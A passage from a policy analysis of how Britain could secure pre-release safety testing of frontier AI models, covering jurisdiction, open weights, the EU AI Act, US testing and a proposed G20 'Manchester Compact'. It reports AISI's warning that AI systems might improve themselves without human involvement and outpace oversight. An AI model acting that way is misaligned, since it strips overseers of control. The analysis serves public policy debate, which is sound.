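A legal duty that applied only to models sold in Britain would not have covered Claude Mythos Preview when Anthropic announced it. But an attacker abroad could use a model that isn't sold in Britain to attack a British hospital.

Parliament could attach the duty to the company instead of the model. Any developer with British revenue above a set threshold would have to disclose every frontier model it trained, including those it used only internally. OpenAI and Anthropic have many British customers, so this could cover their unreleased models. The Commons business committee wants a law that covers training and internal deployment, and that law would need a provision like this to apply to research in California.

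However, the US government would probably object if Britain supervised a company's research in California on the basis that it sells chatbots in the UK. A British regulator would also struggle to discover a model that the developer had not disclosed. A developer with no UK business could ignore the duty.

Parliament could instead base jurisdiction on a model's effects in Britain, as data protection law sometimes does. The Information Commissioner's Office fined the American facial-recognition company Clearview AI £7.5 million in 2022, although Clearview had no British customers at the time. A tribunal overturned the fine in 2023, ruling that the law did not apply. In October 2025 a higher tribunal disagreed and sent the case back. The dispute over jurisdiction had by then lasted more than three years, which may be acceptable when punishing past conduct but would be far too slow for a model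 six weeks from release.

There is a real risk that companies would withhold products. In 2024 Meta decided not to offer the EU its new models that handle both images and text, citing unpredictable regulation. Its main dispute at the time was over data protection, so the decision is weak evidence of how developers would respond to safety testing.

### A developer that publishes open weights

A British law could require a Chinese company with no British office to submit a model to AISI six weeks before uploading its parameters to a public website, but the company would have little reason to obey. It would earn nothing from British users who download the model for free, so a ban on sales wouldn't hurt it.

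Italy had a similar problem in January 2025, when its data protection authority ordered the Chinese developer DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. DeepSeek had told the authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. Its app disappeared from Italian app stores, but Italians could still download the parameters of its models and run them on their own computers.

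Britain would have more control over the companies between the developer and the user. Parliament could stop cloud providers from offering an untested open model to British customers, or stop hospitals and banks from using one. AISI could test the model as soon as it was public, so the ban might last only a few weeks. The ban would protect careful organisations from a badly made model, but it would not stop a criminal from using a downloaded copy.

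The law would be more useful against a company that publishes some open-weight models and sells other products in Britain, as Google and Meta do. Parliament could require such a company to submit each open-weight model for testing before publishing it anywhere, because a model published in California is available in Britain minutes later.

### What the EU law requires

The EU's AI Act covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based and even if the model is free. Its strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has this risk if training it took more than 10^25 calculations. The campaign group ControlAI proposes the same threshold for British licences.

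Some of these duties apply before release, but none requires the developer to wait for approval.

| Stage | Main duties and powers in the EU | Position in the UK |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that the model will reach it | No duty to notify |
| Internal use | Few duties, because the Act largely exempts research and testing before release | No duty to notify |
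| Before launch | The developer must prepare technical documents and assess and reduce serious risks; one based outside the EU must also appoint an EU representative | AISI tests the model if the developer agrees |
| After launch | The developer must report serious incidents; the Commission can demand information, evaluate the model, restrict it and impose fines | Regulators can act within their own fields |

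Many large developers have also signed a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply. Signatories promise to give the Commission a safety report on a high-risk model by the time they launch it, though in some cases the full report can follow up to 15 working days later. The Commission may therefore not receive the main evidence until launch day or later, whereas AISI has often had access to the model itself before launch.

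The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. To evaluate a model, it can demand access through the developer's systems or to the source code, and it can appoint independent experts to help. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

The Commission seems so far to have used the mildest of these powers. The newsletter A Moveable Feed reported, after a G20 meeting in September, that European institutions had begun sending requests for information under the Act. By early December there was no public sign that the Commission had fined a developer or restricted a frontier model. Four months is too short to tell whether the powers work.

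The EU lost access to Mythos in June because of the American export order, before the enforcement powers had started, so this is not a fair test either.

### Should Britain copy it?

The duty to notify would be the most useful part for Britain. AISI, or a new regulator, would learn that a powerful model was coming without relying on the developer's goodwill or on press reports. This would add little work for developers, since those that sell in Europe already have to prepare the notice. Britain would also gain a legal right to test models and the power to penalise developers that refuse, neither of which it has now.

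Copying the whole EU AI Act could make British scrutiny later and more formal. The Commission's strongest powers apply mainly to models already on the market, while AISI has the advantage of testing them earlier. If developers decided the legal minimum was enough, they might stop offering AISI anything beyond it. Britain's market is also much smaller than the EU's, so a developer would find it easier to leave. Parliament could reduce these risks by adopting the Act's duty to notify and adding a deadline, which the Act lacks, for supplying the model before launch.

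### What can Britain learn from American testing?

Testing before release is also voluntary in the US. The federal testing centre, CAISI, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In April its new director lost the job within days, and the replacement resigned after a few months, according to Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*.

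The centre still publishes some of its methods, although it had released none of its regular safety assessments since August. On 24 November it asked for public comments on a draft guide to measuring uplift, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). It also worked with Scale AI on DualChem, a set of 600 questions about chemistry that could serve peaceful or harmful purposes. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale tested about 30 frontier models and found that they often answered questions they had identified as potentially dangerous. Scale keeps the test data private so that developers can't train models on it.

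British officials can learn from published methods and scores, but these won't show what American testers found in a model due out next month. In October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argued that people must not accept AI's high-stakes outputs "entirely on the basis of institutional faith", but Britain would have little else to rely on after a secret American review.

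The White House accord of 29 September does little to help the UK bind developers based abroad. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that the companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. None of these commitments entitles an allied government to see the audit, even if the auditor finds a fault that AISI would want to know about. According to Head Topics, the administration has not specified how it will monitor such pacts.

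In November, the US removed a possible obstacle to sharing. A rule from the previous administration would have required licences to export the parameters of some advanced models, though the government never enforced it. A new rule abolished this requirement on 19 November, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). But the June order against Anthropic used a different part of the regulations, so the US government could probably issue another letter like it.

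### The Manchester Compact

The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20, the group of major economies that includes the United States and China, to agree on AI safety while Britain holds its presidency. He told the Commons Liaison Committee on 30 November 2026 that he hoped leaders would sign a "Manchester Compact" at their summit on 27 and 28 November 2027. 10 Downing Street set out four "guardrails" for it:

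1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
4. AI benefits the public, for example in science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The third comes closest to pre-release testing, but it doesn't specify the details that matter most to AISI: who the experts would be, whether they would see a model before launch, and whether the developer would have to switch off its filters. It also gives nobody the power to stop a release. Burnham had been more direct about access in September. He told the United Nations that Britain would seek one set of global standards to secure the transparency and access it needed, according to *Andy Burnhamas* on the Lithuanian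 site klaipeda.diena.lt.

The vagueness may be partly due to haste. *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, enikos.gr's Greek summary of Politico's reporting, says Burnham and his team were still working on the four principles the weekend before the Monday hearing. Lord Clement-Jones, who chairs Parliament's cross-party group on AI, said the principles needed much more work.

### AISI's letter

AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Burnham on 29 November, and the government published the letter the next day. They wrote that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", but stressed that they were "highly uncertain". Their main concern was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human involvement, and they thought this had come much closer in recent months. They also found "no reliable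 evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, The Straits Times reported.

Burnham had asked AISI to set out its strongest concerns in time for his appearance before MPs, according to a source quoted by enikos.gr. The letter is therefore expert advice that also served a political purpose. It is more credible because AISI stated its uncertainty, but it is not a neutral survey of the evidence.

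According to UA.News, the letter warned that signs of recursive self-improvement might appear only after the process had begun. If so, a test shortly before launch could come months too late, because the process would begin inside the company. A British law that applied only to sales would have the same weakness.

Burnham promised that AISI would publish details of new international standards before G20 leaders met in Miami in December. These could help even without a treaty. If AISI, CAISSI and other testers all measured models' hacking ability in the same way, Britain could make better use of another country's results for a model it could not test itself. But Andrew Strait, who worked at AISI until August, expected fully developed standards to take years.

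### American opposition to global rules

Burnham has described Britain's role as being "honest brokers" between other countries. When he called for a "single set of global principles and standards" in September, Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme", according to a Bloomberg report carried by Business Standard.

By then the United States had already won support for its approach in the G20. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (Stan, 2026) reports a White House official saying that Washington would press members not to create new bodies to oversee AI. Ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 and 2 September and agreed the Carolina Principles, which favour using existing sector-specific rules. Forkast reported that the principles are not binding and that leaders would formally review them in December. China also supported the principles,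 according to A Moveable Feed. Ministers announced a separate agreement, *The AI Prosperity Compact* (G20, 2026), which deals with productivity and skills.

The Carolina Principles resemble Britain's policy of leaving most AI to existing regulators, so Burnham may find it awkward to argue against them. But they don't rule out his plan, because countries could share test results or agree on independent checks without creating a new oversight body.

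The G20 also has a record of agreeing on AI in general terms. *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race* (Turobov, 2025) examined 71 G20 documents from 2016 to 2024 and found no language of competition or rivalry in their passages on AI governance. The documents included a non-binding set of AI principles from 2019. This record suggests that the G20 could produce some kind of Manchester Compact, but it is weak evidence that members would accept a duty to open their companies' models to one another.

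Relations outside the G20 were less friendly. *Draft US Letter Tells 35 Partners to Pick an AI Coalition* (Diarra, 2026) reports that Reuters obtained an unsent American draft letter telling 35 partner countries to choose the US-led AI coalition over a new Chinese organisation. Washington may never have sent it, but a government that wants its partners to choose sides has little use for a neutral mediator.

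British officials were reportedly planning to begin with technical standards that AI companies could largely oversee themselves. They expected the United States, China or both to resist a formal agreement on regulation much more strongly. Companies have been willing to sign softer promises. Executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other firms attended King Charles's launch of the Dumfries House Principles for AI on 4 December. The principles ask developers and the businesses that use their models to share responsibility for foreseeable harm, but their backers did not design them to shape regulation, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

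### Could an agreement secure access that a statute could not?

An agreement with the United States could make it legal for an American company to share a model when export controls would otherwise forbid it, which no British Act can do. The United States set a precedent in 2024, when it exempted much of its trade in military technology with Britain and Australia from licensing as part of the AUKUS security partnership. A similar exemption could name AISI as an approved tester and let it start work at the same time as CAISI.

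An agreement vaguer than a formal exemption would be much less useful to Britain. The UK and US governments signed a memorandum on testing models together in April 2024, but it did not prevent the restrictions of 2026. The US could withdraw even a formal exemption whenever it wanted, but doing so would at least require a public decision that Britain could contest.

An exemption would also leave the developer free to refuse. To remove both obstacles, Britain would need American permission for the company to share and a British law requiring it to do so. This is possible in principle, but the Trump administration would be unlikely to agree, since it would be helping a foreign government regulate American companies.

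Britain might do better to start with countries that share its problem. In April, Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said Britain would work with France, Germany, Canada and other "middle powers" on AI security (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). If countries that provided 30% of a developer's revenue all required the same test before launch, losing their custom for a month would cost the developer up to 2.5% of its annual revenue, compared with about 0.3% for Britain alone. Agreeing on the test would take time, and France and Germany would have to work largely through the EU because the AI Act sets common rules for all its members. The group still couldn't overrule an American export order.

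Britain would need China's cooperation on Chinese open-weight models, because no British law could achieve what Beijing could, which is to require Chinese developers to let foreign experts test a model before publication. The four guardrails don't explicitly include such a requirement, and one Labour MP complained to Politico that neither Beijing nor Washington knew what Britain wanted from the G20. Jonathan Black, a former G20 negotiator for British prime ministers, expected detailed talks to begin only in 2027 and the meetings up to March to largely settle what leaders would try to agree in November.
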